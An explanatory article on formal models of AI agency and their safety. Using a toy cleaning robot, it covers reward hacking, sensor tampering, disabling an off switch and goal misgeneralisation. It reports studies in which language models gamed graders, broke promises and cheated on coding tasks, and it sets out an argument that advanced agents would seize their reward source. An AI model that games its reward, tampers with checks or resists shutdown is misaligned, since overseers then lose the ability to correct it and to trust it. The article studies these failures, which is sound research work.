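# Formal models of agency in AI and how safely each can be deployed

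## What a formal model of an agent has to specify

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations from its surroundings and chooses actions, and whose behaviour people model as pursuing an objective. Thermostats, chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that run commands on a computer are all agents in this sense. A formal model of agency specifies mathematically what the agent can observe, what it can do, what it is trying to achieve, and how it chooses between actions.

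Reinforcement learning trains an agent with a numerical reward after each action. Planning searches a description of the world for a course of action that brings about a stated condition. In expected-utility theory, the agent chooses whatever scores best on average under a utility function. In active inference, the agent acts to make its observations match the ones it prefers. These four formalisms share most of their components. They differ mainly in which part of the model specifies the goal, and this affects how safely a system built on them can be deployed.

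### The loop, and a robot to run it on

Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a loop that most formal models of an agent share. The agent keeps an internal state, which summarizes what has happened so far. A rule called the policy turns that state into an action. The environment responds with an observation, the agent updates its state, and the loop repeats. To update its state, the agent can predict what its action will lead to, then correct the prediction against what it observes. Prediction requires a world model, a description of how the environment responds to actions, which a programmer can write or the agent can learn from data. Some agents have no world model and choose actions directly from observations.

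*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) uses a cleaning robot to illustrate a range of hazards. In one case, the robot experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. In another, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) retells, it gains reward by blocking its own vision, perhaps with a towel, so that it no longer sees any mess.

A version small enough to work by hand goes like this. The robot runs for ten steps, and at the start of every step the floor gets dirty. The robot then does one of three things:

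- It can clean, which leaves the floor clean with probability 0.8.
- It can fit a cover over its own dirt sensor.
- It can disable its off switch.

Covering and disabling each take a whole step, so the floor stays dirty. Every step ends with a sensor reading, "clean" or "dirty", which is always correct while the sensor is uncovered. The step in which the robot fits the cover still ends with a correct "dirty". From the next step on, the covered sensor always reads "clean".

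### States, rewards and time

The state is whatever one needs to know about the world now to predict what will happen next. For the robot, it includes the floor (clean or dirty), the sensor (open, being covered, or covered) and the off switch (working or disabled), which gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible states. The Markov assumption is that once the state and the action are known, earlier history adds nothing to the prediction. Murphy notes that this loses no generality in principle, since a modeller can always include more of the past in the state.

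A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a decision problem in this form. A more recent survey by other hands, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), defines it as a tuple of five elements, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states, 12 of them for the robot.
- A is the set of actions: clean, cover, disable.
- P gives the transition probabilities, meaning how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action. The robot's 0.8 belongs here.
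- R is the reward function. It returns a number for each move from one state to another under a given action.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent adds up its rewards. The discounted total, called the return, is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. According to Murphy, γ keeps this sum finite when the horizon is infinite, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it also favours reaching rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. Another interpretation is that 1 − γ is the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. Under that interpretation, an agent that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 looks about 20 steps, or two seconds, ahead. An agent with γ = 0 considers only its immediate reward.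 The cleaning robot has a known horizon of ten steps, so γ can simply be 1.

The off switch does nothing in this version because nobody presses it. A model of shutdown must also include a person, a probability that the person presses the switch, and a state in which the robot is off.

An MDP assumes that the agent sees the state. When it doesn't, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) writes it as (S, A, P, r, O, Z, γ). Five of the symbols carry over from the MDP, with the reward function written as a lowercase r. O is the set of possible observations, and Z gives the probability of each observation in each state. The policy now takes as its input either the history of observations and actions or a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in.

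Suppose the robot has just cleaned. Before it reads the sensor, it should assign probability 0.8 to the floor being clean. If the sensor is open and reads "clean", Bayes' rule gives 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 1, so the floor is certain to be clean. If the sensor is covered, it reads "clean" whether or not the floor is clean, so the calculation is 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8 and the probability doesn't change. With an open sensor and a memory of its own actions, the robot in effect faces an MDP, but if it covers the sensor, it faces a POMDP. The arithmetic is easy for 12 states, but Murphy calls exact belief states, and the best policy based on them, "wildly intractable" in general, and practical systems use approximations.

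Both tuples describe the problem an agent faces, but neither contains a policy, which would specify how the agent acts. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no clear standard model of an agent. In the paper's view, particular algorithms don't fill this gap, because an algorithm is one way an agent could work and not an account of what agents are. The tuples do contain the goal, but they list the reward function R alongside the transition function P, as if what the designer wants were another fact about the environment.

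### Where the goal sits

Reward is only one place to put it.

| Formalism | Form of the goal | One way to write "keep the floor clean" |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A reward signal, received step by step | 1 for each step that ends with the reading "clean" |
| Planning | A condition on states | The floor is clean after the last step |
| Expected-utility agents | A utility over outcomes | The number of steps, out of ten, that end with a clean floor |
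| Active inference | A probability distribution over observations or states | High probability on the reading "clean" |

Two of the entries in the last column concern the floor and two concern the sensor's reading, which may not match the floor if the sensor is covered. The formalism does not always determine which of the two to use. A designer could define the reward on the true state of the floor, if the machine had some way to find it out.

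The rows can often be translated into one another. Murphy describes goal-conditioned MDPs, which turn a planner's goal condition into a reward of 1 when the state matches the goal and 0 otherwise. An active inference agent ranks its plans by expected free energy, which *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) breaks into expected information gain and expected value. The designer still has to supply the preferences behind the value term, and *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) treats this as effectively the same as designing a reward function. Someone specifying preferences can therefore make the same mistakes as someone designing a reward.

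### Describing, programming and training

The same equations can describe a system from outside, specify a program, or specify a training process. A result about one does not necessarily hold for the others.

An outside observer has wide freedom in how to describe a system as an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every system with inputs and outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°", and a rock fits the goal of rolling down a hill. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits every possible behaviour, because all behaviours earn the same reward. The observer also chooses where to draw the line between agent and environment. A robot's sensor can be counted as part of the robot or part of the room, and this choice can change quantities such as the optimal policy.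 Abel and colleagues conclude, by philosophical argument rather than formal proof, that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes three classes of information processing instead and reserves genuine agency for the highest. The objection seems weak, since it mostly restates what Abel, Barreto and colleagues set out to defend. More practically for safety, a goal inferred from behaviour is a summary of that behaviour. The summary may be useful, which was the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test for calling something an agent, but it doesn't guarantee what the system will do in situations where nobody has observed it.

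A programmer can also write code that computes the objective outright: the program works out the expected score of each option and takes the best. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies an agent of this sort. By definition its policy π is the one that maximises

Σₒ ρ*(o | π) r̂(o),

where r̂ is the proxy reward that stands in for what the designer really wanted, and ρ*(o | π) is the true probability of outcome o under that policy. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) likewise reasons about a robot that weighs expected utilities. A human can press the robot's off switch and the robot can disable it. If the robot treats a press as evidence that its estimate of its own utility was wrong, it has a positive incentive to leave the switch alone, provided the human is not too irrational.

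When a policy is produced by training, the training program applies the objective. It computes a reward and adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more likely in similar situations. The finished policy need not compute the reward or represent it at all.

This is why the off-switch result need not hold for a trained system. Its proof assumes a robot that compares expected utilities and learns from the human's choice. A neural network trained on simulated off-switch games, and rewarded whenever the human is satisfied, may well learn to leave the switch alone. But the theorem covers the network only if it carries out the comparison in the proof, or reliably behaves as if it did, including in situations that never came up in training. High reward in training cannot show that. If the cleaning robot is trained with the cover locked in a cupboard, a policy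 that tracks the floor and a policy that tracks the reading will both clean at every step and earn the same reward. The two policies may behave differently once somebody leaves the cupboard open.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued against treating trained agents as reward maximisers by definition. If a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a can, he argued, the training strengthens whatever computations led to that, such as "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it". Selecting for reward also selects, just as much, for everything that reliably accompanies reward. Some convergence theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will reach the policy with the highest reward, but Turner replied that they require far more exploration than a real agent could survive, since a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

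Turner's argument shows that training need not produce a reward maximiser, but leaves open the possibility that it will. Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, list several kinds of motivation that could do about equally well in training: seeking reward itself, seeking some later goal that good training scores help achieve, or following a patchwork of narrower drives that together earn high reward. Which of these a system ends up with depends on more than the reward, including what the system had learned beforehand. Turner set aside this earlier learning for language models, which learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. That is a large gap now that many agents are language models and mix several of the formalisms. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its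 training as an important advance, which suggests that such predictions are still far off.

This caution applies to proofs of danger as well as proofs of safety, because a theorem that a perfect maximiser would cause a disaster does not establish that a trained network will. The ten-step robot is an exception because it is small enough for a learning algorithm to repeatedly try all three actions in every reachable state and settle on the best policy. We can therefore use calculations about the robot to work out what follows from maximising a given objective. We need separate empirical evidence to know whether a large trained network maximises such an objective.

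### Four questions for each formalism

The first question about each formalism is who writes the goal. For the robot, an engineer might specify a reward, a condition the floor must meet, or a table of preferred sensor readings. In other designs, the agent has to learn the goal from people, so the result depends on which people it learns from.

A formal model also has to specify what happens when the goal is wrong. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) opens with King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold and loses his food and his daughter as a result. The robot's case is more typical. The engineer cares about the state of the floor but bases the reward on the sensor reading, because that is what the robot can observe.

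A formal model must also specify whether people can intervene once the agent is running. The robot's off switch is in the model only because the modeller included it in the state and gave the robot an action that disables it. Without these, the model cannot represent the robot tampering with its switch, so no proof within the model can rule out tampering.

The last question is what people can check before they use an agent. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) uses Ortega and Maini's division of safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Assurance covers whether people can interpret an agent's policy and turn the agent off easily and safely. A patient reader could look up what the ten-step robot's policy does in every state. People can't do this for a large neural network, so it matters a great deal whether the design keeps its goal in a form they can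 read.

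## Reinforcement learning and goals given as reward

A reinforcement learner starts with no information about which actions lead to reward. It acts, receives a reward, adjusts its policy and acts again. The designer specifies the goal only through the reward. For this to work, the reward must be able to express the goal and training on it must produce a policy that pursues the goal, and either condition can fail while the other holds.

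### From rewards to a policy

The return from step t onwards equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after:

Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

The value of a state is the return an agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. Under the best policy, values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ E V*(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over the states that action a might lead to. The value of a state is the best available combination of immediate reward and expected future value.

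In the cleaning robot example, suppose the reward is 1 for each step that ends with the reading "clean", γ = 1, and the sensor cover is locked away. We can solve the equation backwards from the end by including the number of steps left in the state. With one step left, cleaning is worth 0.8 and disabling the off switch is worth 0. With two steps left, cleaning is worth 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and disabling the switch is worth 0 + 0.8 = 0.8. With ten steps left, the best action is to clean, which is worth 8. If the robot can reach the cover, fitting it first is worth 9, and doing so is a case of reward tampering.

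That calculation used the probability 0.8, which a learner usually doesn't know. Value-based methods estimate values from experience instead. Q-learning, for example, keeps a number Q(s, a) for the return expected after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. It repeats these steps:

1. Take an action, usually the one with the highest Q.
2. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
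3. Move the old estimate a fraction η of the way towards what has just happened: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Suppose η is 0.1 and the estimate for cleaning on the robot's last step starts at 0. A "clean" reading raises the estimate to 0.1, a second raises it to 0.19, and a "dirty" reading then lowers it to 0.171. Over many runs, the estimate fluctuates around 0.8. The policy changes only when one action's estimate overtakes another's.

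Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Suppose the robot has one score for cleaning and one for disabling the switch, and the softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities of 0.5 each. Its average reward on the last step is then 0.4. If it cleans and the sensor reads "clean", the reward is 0.6 above average, so the learner raises the score for cleaning and lowers the other. With a step size of 1, the probability of cleaning rises to 0.65. If the cleaning had failed, the same rule would have lowered the probability to 0.40, although cleaning was the right choice.

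Noise in policy gradient estimates can make learning slow, according to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning*. Actor-critic methods reduce this noise by comparing the results of the policy (the actor) with an average estimated by a learned value function (the critic). Despite the noise, policy gradients provably reach a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, whereas Q-learning may diverge when it approximates its values.

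*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) classifies both families as model-free because neither learns how actions change the world. Model-based methods usually learn the transition probabilities and rewards, and then compute a policy from them. They tend to need fewer real trials and can be easier to check. For example, a simple model-based robot would store an explicit prediction that covering the sensor leads to "clean" readings, whereas a model-free one would store only a high number for the action "cover".

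### Which goals fit into a reward

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward, received over time captures everything people mean by goals and purposes.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the latest state and action. One example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that choose a different action in each state.

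Suppose a robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall and can mop or vacuum in either. Its owner wants it to mop one room and vacuum the other, and doesn't care which. The robot's reward is kₘ for mopping the kitchen and kᵥ for vacuuming it, and hₘ and hᵥ for doing the same in the hall. The acceptable policies earn kₘ + hᵥ and kᵥ + hₘ per round, and the unacceptable ones earn kₘ + hₘ and kᵥ + hᵥ. Both pairs add up to the same total, so no choice of rewards makes both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones. The problem disappears if the state records which tool the robot used last, because the designer can then reward changing tools.

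Abel, Dabney and colleagues also tested random tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward. They gave an efficient algorithm for finding a reward for a given task and finite environment, or determining that none exists. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them. A designer who is unsure where the robot will operate may therefore be unable to write a correct reward.

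Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a Markov reward suffices. They treat a goal as a preference between prospects, where a prospect assigns probabilities to possible histories. A suitable reward and discount exist if and only if the preference meets five conditions, of which the first four are the classical axioms of expected utility:

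- Completeness: given any two prospects, the preference ranks one above the other or rates them equal.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third prospect, at the same odds, never changes which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

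Under the fifth condition, an earlier step can weaken a later preference but can't reverse it. The two-room task breaks this condition because the robot should vacuum the hall if it mopped the kitchen, and mop the hall if it vacuumed the kitchen.

Limits on risk can violate independence. Suppose an owner wants as much cleaning as possible, provided the expected number of breakages is at most 0.1. A slow plan breaks nothing. A fast plan cleans more but has 0.2 expected breakages, so the owner prefers the slow one. Now suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the robot carries out the chosen plan or stays off. The fast plan then has 0.1 expected breakages, which is within the limit, and it still cleans more on average, so the owner prefers it. Bowling and colleagues give an example of the same form for constrained MDPs, in which an agent maximises one reward subject to limits on others.

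Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan use these conditions in their case against three "dogmas" of the field. The first is its focus on environments at the expense of agents. The second is treating learning as a search for a solution, after which learning stops. They would rather study agents that keep adapting. The third is the reward hypothesis. Completeness requires that any two experiences be comparable, though some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice can't be compared. Independence excludes objectives sensitive to risk. They recommend dropping the first two dogmas but keeping reward as one language for goals among several.

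Defenders of the hypothesis have good replies to some of this. People often behave irrationally, but Bowling and colleagues point out that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. Several counterexamples also disappear once the state includes more history. Having many drives is not an obstacle in itself, because a fixed function can combine them into one number. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticises the hypothesis but accepts this point, and sees the difficulty in the form some drives take. Defenders can also insist that a preference that violates independence is a mistake and not a goal.

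That last reply is hard to accept for safety limits. A penalty for each breakage still lets the robot break things when the extra cleaning is worth more than the penalty, whereas a limit is meant to rule out such trades beyond a certain point. Designers can instead use constrained, risk-sensitive or temporal-logic goals, which *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists as more expressive than Markov reward. All three still allow the step-by-step calculation that the Bellman equation makes possible.

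### What training selects

A reward can express the goal perfectly and still produce a policy that pursues something else. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but this doesn't settle which computations survive. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) analyses a simple case, a language model that behaves like a mixture of fixed policies. Policy i has weight wᵢ and earns an expected reward rᵢ in training. If r̄ is the average reward of the mixture, gradient ascent changes the score that determines policy i's weight at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). Policies that earn less than the best therefore eventually lose their weight. If two policies tie for best, the one that started with more weight gains on the other, so the outcome depends partly on what the model was already inclined to do.

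The experiment used a small language model and multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. The researchers first taught the model two policies in equal parts. "Alice" answered A questions and refused B questions, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on A questions alone. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Because the researchers had planted both policies, the result shows that this effect can occur, but not how often it does.

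*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where two goals earn the same reward in training but differ elsewhere. The robot trained with its cover locked in a cupboard is one example. If the policy then competently pursues the unintended goal in a new situation, the failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

The standard demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end, even though the reward had been correct throughout. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reran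 the experiment and found that a standard agent didn't seek out the coin, getting it in 59% of test levels, against 56% for a baseline agent.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with it anywhere. But designers can vary only the features they think of varying. Changing the training objective may also help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that the failure can occur when training approximately maximises expected reward, but not when it minimises the worst-case shortfall from the best policy. Current methods only partly achieve the second objective.

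Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals agents pursue when their training is consistent with more than one. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on two different goals in turn, and then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 new environments. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. The agents were small networks in toy mazes, but language models are also trained in stages, so the order of stages may matter for them too.

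In language models, the unintended goal can be the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using saved versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

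A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. The training run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so these numbers don't describe the o3 that the public used, but they show that the model became more sensitive to the grader during reinforcement learning. There are signs of this sensitivity in newer models too. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their output to it.

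A policy can score perfectly in training even if, like the CoinRun agent, it ignores the coin that its reward comes from, or, like the late o3 version, it follows the grader too closely. More varied tasks help with the first problem because they penalise running past the coin. They may not help with the second, because a policy that correctly predicts the grader's scores will also do well on every new task.

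### Means treated as ends

Rewards often contain both a goal and advice about how to reach it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how harmful this can be in an environment with three states. An agent starts in a common state with reward 0 and at each step has only a small probability, say 0.01, of moving to a stepping stone with reward −1. There it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a reward of, say, 20, and then return to the common state.

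With these numbers, an agent that always moves on earns an average of about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer gives the stepping stone a reward of 1 because it is useful. Staying on the stone forever then earns 1 per step, while always moving on earns an average of about 0.21. An agent that maximises this mistaken reward will stay, and its true reward will be −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

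Reward functions learned from human choices are prone to this mistake. A person comparing two short clips of behaviour tends to favour the one that leaves the agent better placed, so the choice partly reflects future reward. A common method of reward learning treats the choice as a judgement of only the reward within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the method learns the value function (plus a constant) instead of the reward. They cite an agent trained on a learned reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching the key.

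The theorem about severe failure covers only the three-state example. The paper predicts similar trouble wherever a high-reward state is hard to revisit and a useful but unrewarding one is easy to revisit. It gives the hypothetical example of an AI therapist that keeps a patient practising short exercises because a cured patient would bring the AI no more reward.

Abel and Ho describe a known way to stop an agent from collecting reward by going in circles. A designer who writes the reward by hand can reward progress towards the goal and subtract an equal amount when the agent loses that progress. This method is hard to apply to a learned reward, because nobody has separated the ends from the means in it.

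A policy can also learn to treat a means as the goal when the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where keys were scarce, rewarding them only for using keys to open chests. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were useless.

### Exploration as a hazard

These failures all concern what an agent has learned, but trial and error also carries risks while the agent is still learning. Even with a perfect reward, the agent can't estimate the result of an action that neither it nor anyone else has tried. If the reward includes a large penalty for putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, a robot learns about the penalty only after putting the mop there.

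A common exploration rule, ε-greedy, chooses the best-known action with probability 1 − ε and a random one otherwise. If ε is 0.1 and the robot chooses among its three actions, it picks "disable the off switch" with probability 0.1/3 at each step, even if it already rates cleaning highest. Over ten steps, it has a 29% chance of doing so at least once. This is harmless in a simulation that resets after every run, but on a real robot the switch may stay disabled.

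More refined exploration rules don't necessarily avoid the problem. Boltzmann exploration tries actions with lower estimated reward less often, which protects the agent only from harms it already has some estimate of. Exploration bonuses add reward for actions the agent has seldom tried, so they encourage the actions it knows least about. A model-based agent can test actions in its model first, but a learned model is least reliable about actions missing from its data.

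Designers can reduce the risk by training the agent in simulation or on human demonstrations, or by adding a shield that blocks known dangers. All three require someone to know in advance roughly where the danger lies. Designers can also lower ε to zero before deployment, so that the policy no longer experiments once in use. This conflicts with Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan's proposal that agents should never stop learning, because an agent that keeps learning by trial will also keep trying actions whose effects it doesn't know.

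## Reward hacking and reward tampering

If a designer gives a cleaning robot one unit of reward for each gram of dirt it picks up, the robot can earn a high reward by emptying its bag onto the floor and picking the dirt up again. This is reward hacking but not reward tampering, because the scale in the bag is accurate and the reward program does what the designer wrote, but the designer rewarded the wrong thing. If the designer instead gives a reward of 1 each time a dirt sensor reads "clean", the reward works well as long as the reading matches the floor. A robot that covers the sensor is both reward hacking and reward tampering, because the robot itself stops the reading from matching the floor.

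*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two forms of tampering. An agent can tamper with the reward function by changing the program that computes the reward, or the human feedback that trains it. It can also tamper with the program's input, for example by covering a sensor. In the paper's example, a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. A robot that turns its head also changes what its camera shows, but this isn't tampering because the change is within the range its designers intended.

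Africa and Ting (2026) point out in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that reward hacking and reward tampering need different solutions. Designers can fix ordinary reward hacking with a better reward, but to prevent tampering they need a system in which the agent can't control its reward signal. Rewarding the robot for a clean floor instead of collected dirt would stop it from spilling dirt. But if the reward depends only on the sensor reading and favours "clean", the robot may also be able to earn it by covering the sensor.

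### When covering the sensor pays

Suppose the robot runs for n steps and receives 1 for each "clean" reading. Cleaning at every step earns 0.8n on average. Covering the sensor first earns 0 on that step, which still ends with a correct "dirty", and 1 on each of the n − 1 steps that follow. Covering therefore pays when

n − 1 > 0.8n, that is, when n > 5.

Over five steps, both plans earn a total reward of 4. Over ten steps, covering the sensor earns 9 and cleaning earns 8, and over a hundred steps they earn 99 and 80. The best policy is to cover the sensor immediately or never, because each step spent cleaning first earns 0.8 on average, while a step with the sensor covered earns 1.

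Once the cover is on, every action earns a reward of 1, so cleaning earns nothing extra. In a ten-step run, a robot that happens to keep cleaning leaves the floor clean after 7.2 steps on average, while one that does anything else never leaves it clean.

In an endless run with discount factor γ, cleaning has a total discounted reward of 0.8/(1 − γ) and covering has γ/(1 − γ), so covering yields more when γ exceeds 0.8. This is equivalent to the five-step threshold, because a run that has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step lasts five steps on average when γ = 0.8.

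The reward, the sensor and the robot's abilities are the same in a five-step run and a six-step run, so a longer horizon alone can turn a harmless reward into a harmful one. An engineer who tests the robot only on short runs won't see the problem. Obstacles raise the threshold but don't remove it. If fetching and fitting the cover takes ten steps, the robot gains from covering the sensor in runs longer than 50 steps. Better cleaning also raises the threshold. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time gains from a one-step cover only in runs longer than 100 steps.

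*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training agents with a short horizon. Training adjusts each action according to its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. A cleaning robot trained this way has no reason to cover its sensor unless the overseer approves, because fitting the cover earns no immediate reward.

One test of MONA used a small grid world in which an agent can block the camera that monitors it and then score twice instead of once. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the released data. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. With MONA and an exact overseer, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath then replaced the exact overseer with learned ones. The best of these runs also showed no hacking,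 but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were very short, so that figure may reflect too little training.

An agent with a short horizon can't learn good long-term strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. A short horizon also can't prevent hacks that yield reward immediately. Africa and Ting prove that if some action always yields the maximum reward at once, and honest actions always yield less on average, the best policy takes that action at every discount factor, including zero. The robot's cover falls outside this result only because fitting it takes a step.

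### The argument that advanced agents would intervene

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent with long-term goals would seize control of the source of its reward, with catastrophic results. Cohen explains their thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward.

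Everything the agent has observed fits two hypotheses about its reward. The reward may be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is true by holding a paper marked "1" in front of the camera. If the reward rises to 1, the agent can get the most reward by controlling the camera and preventing anyone from taking it back. More energy could always make the reward a little more secure, so the agent would compete with people for energy. According to a summary from the University of Oxford, the agent would win, leaving people without the energy to grow food.

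The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Each is open to objection:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from. The main objection is that a trained policy may not be trying to get reward at all, and so may have no use for such hypotheses.
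2. The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally. Designers may be able to prevent this, for instance by penalising an agent for departing from a trusted policy. However, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this penalty becomes unreliable for advanced agents when a learned prediction stands in for the trusted policy.
3. The agent has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical signal. Narrow training could create such a bias. For an agent that has only ever encountered chess, "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a theory about computer memory. Cohen accepts this example but expects agents that work in the real world to model their own hardware too.
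4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little. With a short horizon, though, a test can use up much of what the agent could earn, and an agent that has stopped learning gains nothing from it.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough available actions can probably do it. A missing proof of impossibility is weak evidence, and physical containment might supply the proof. Cohen has designed such a system, which seals the agent and its operator in together until the episode ends.
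6. An advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win. People start with control of the hardware and the power supply, so winning may require abilities that no agent ever reaches. Cohen treats the assumption as close to a definition of "sufficiently advanced", which leaves open whether anyone will build such an agent.

The cleaning robot shows how the third and fourth assumptions depend on the horizon. Suppose the robot will run for n steps and doesn't know whether its reward follows the sensor reading or the floor itself. It assigns probability q to the reading. If it covers the sensor and then keeps cleaning, it earns n − 1 if the reward follows the reading and 0.8(n − 1) if the reward follows the floor. If it never covers the sensor, it earns 0.8n either way. Covering is therefore worth trying when q > 4/(n − 1). This threshold is 44% for a ten-step run,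 4% for a hundred steps and 0.04% for ten thousand. Over a long enough run, the robot will test the hypothesis that reward follows the reading even if it has a strong bias against it.

### Whether trained policies maximise reward

The calculation assumes that the robot compares expected rewards. But as Turner argued, training strengthens whatever computations led to reward, and these need not include any aim of getting it. Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to pursue reward deliberately. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, has to work out what produces points and then do it. Cohen argues that once the agent found that this strategy works, it would find that it works elsewhere too.

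This shows that a capable policy must be able to work out where reward comes from, but not that it will use this ability in every setting. A person can work out how a slot machine pays without wanting to gamble, and an agent might try to score points in a game only because it was instructed to play well.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used reinforcement learning to train two open language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks with exploitable scoring. Both models learned to exploit the scoring, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. Both also hacked more than the original models on new coding tasks.

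The gains were uneven across tasks, whereas a general drive for reward should have produced similar gains wherever there was a score to exploit. In a maze task, for example, the model exploited the reward function the few times it found the file containing it, but it seldom looked for the file. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. They caution that the training may have been too short and that nearly all of it involved software.

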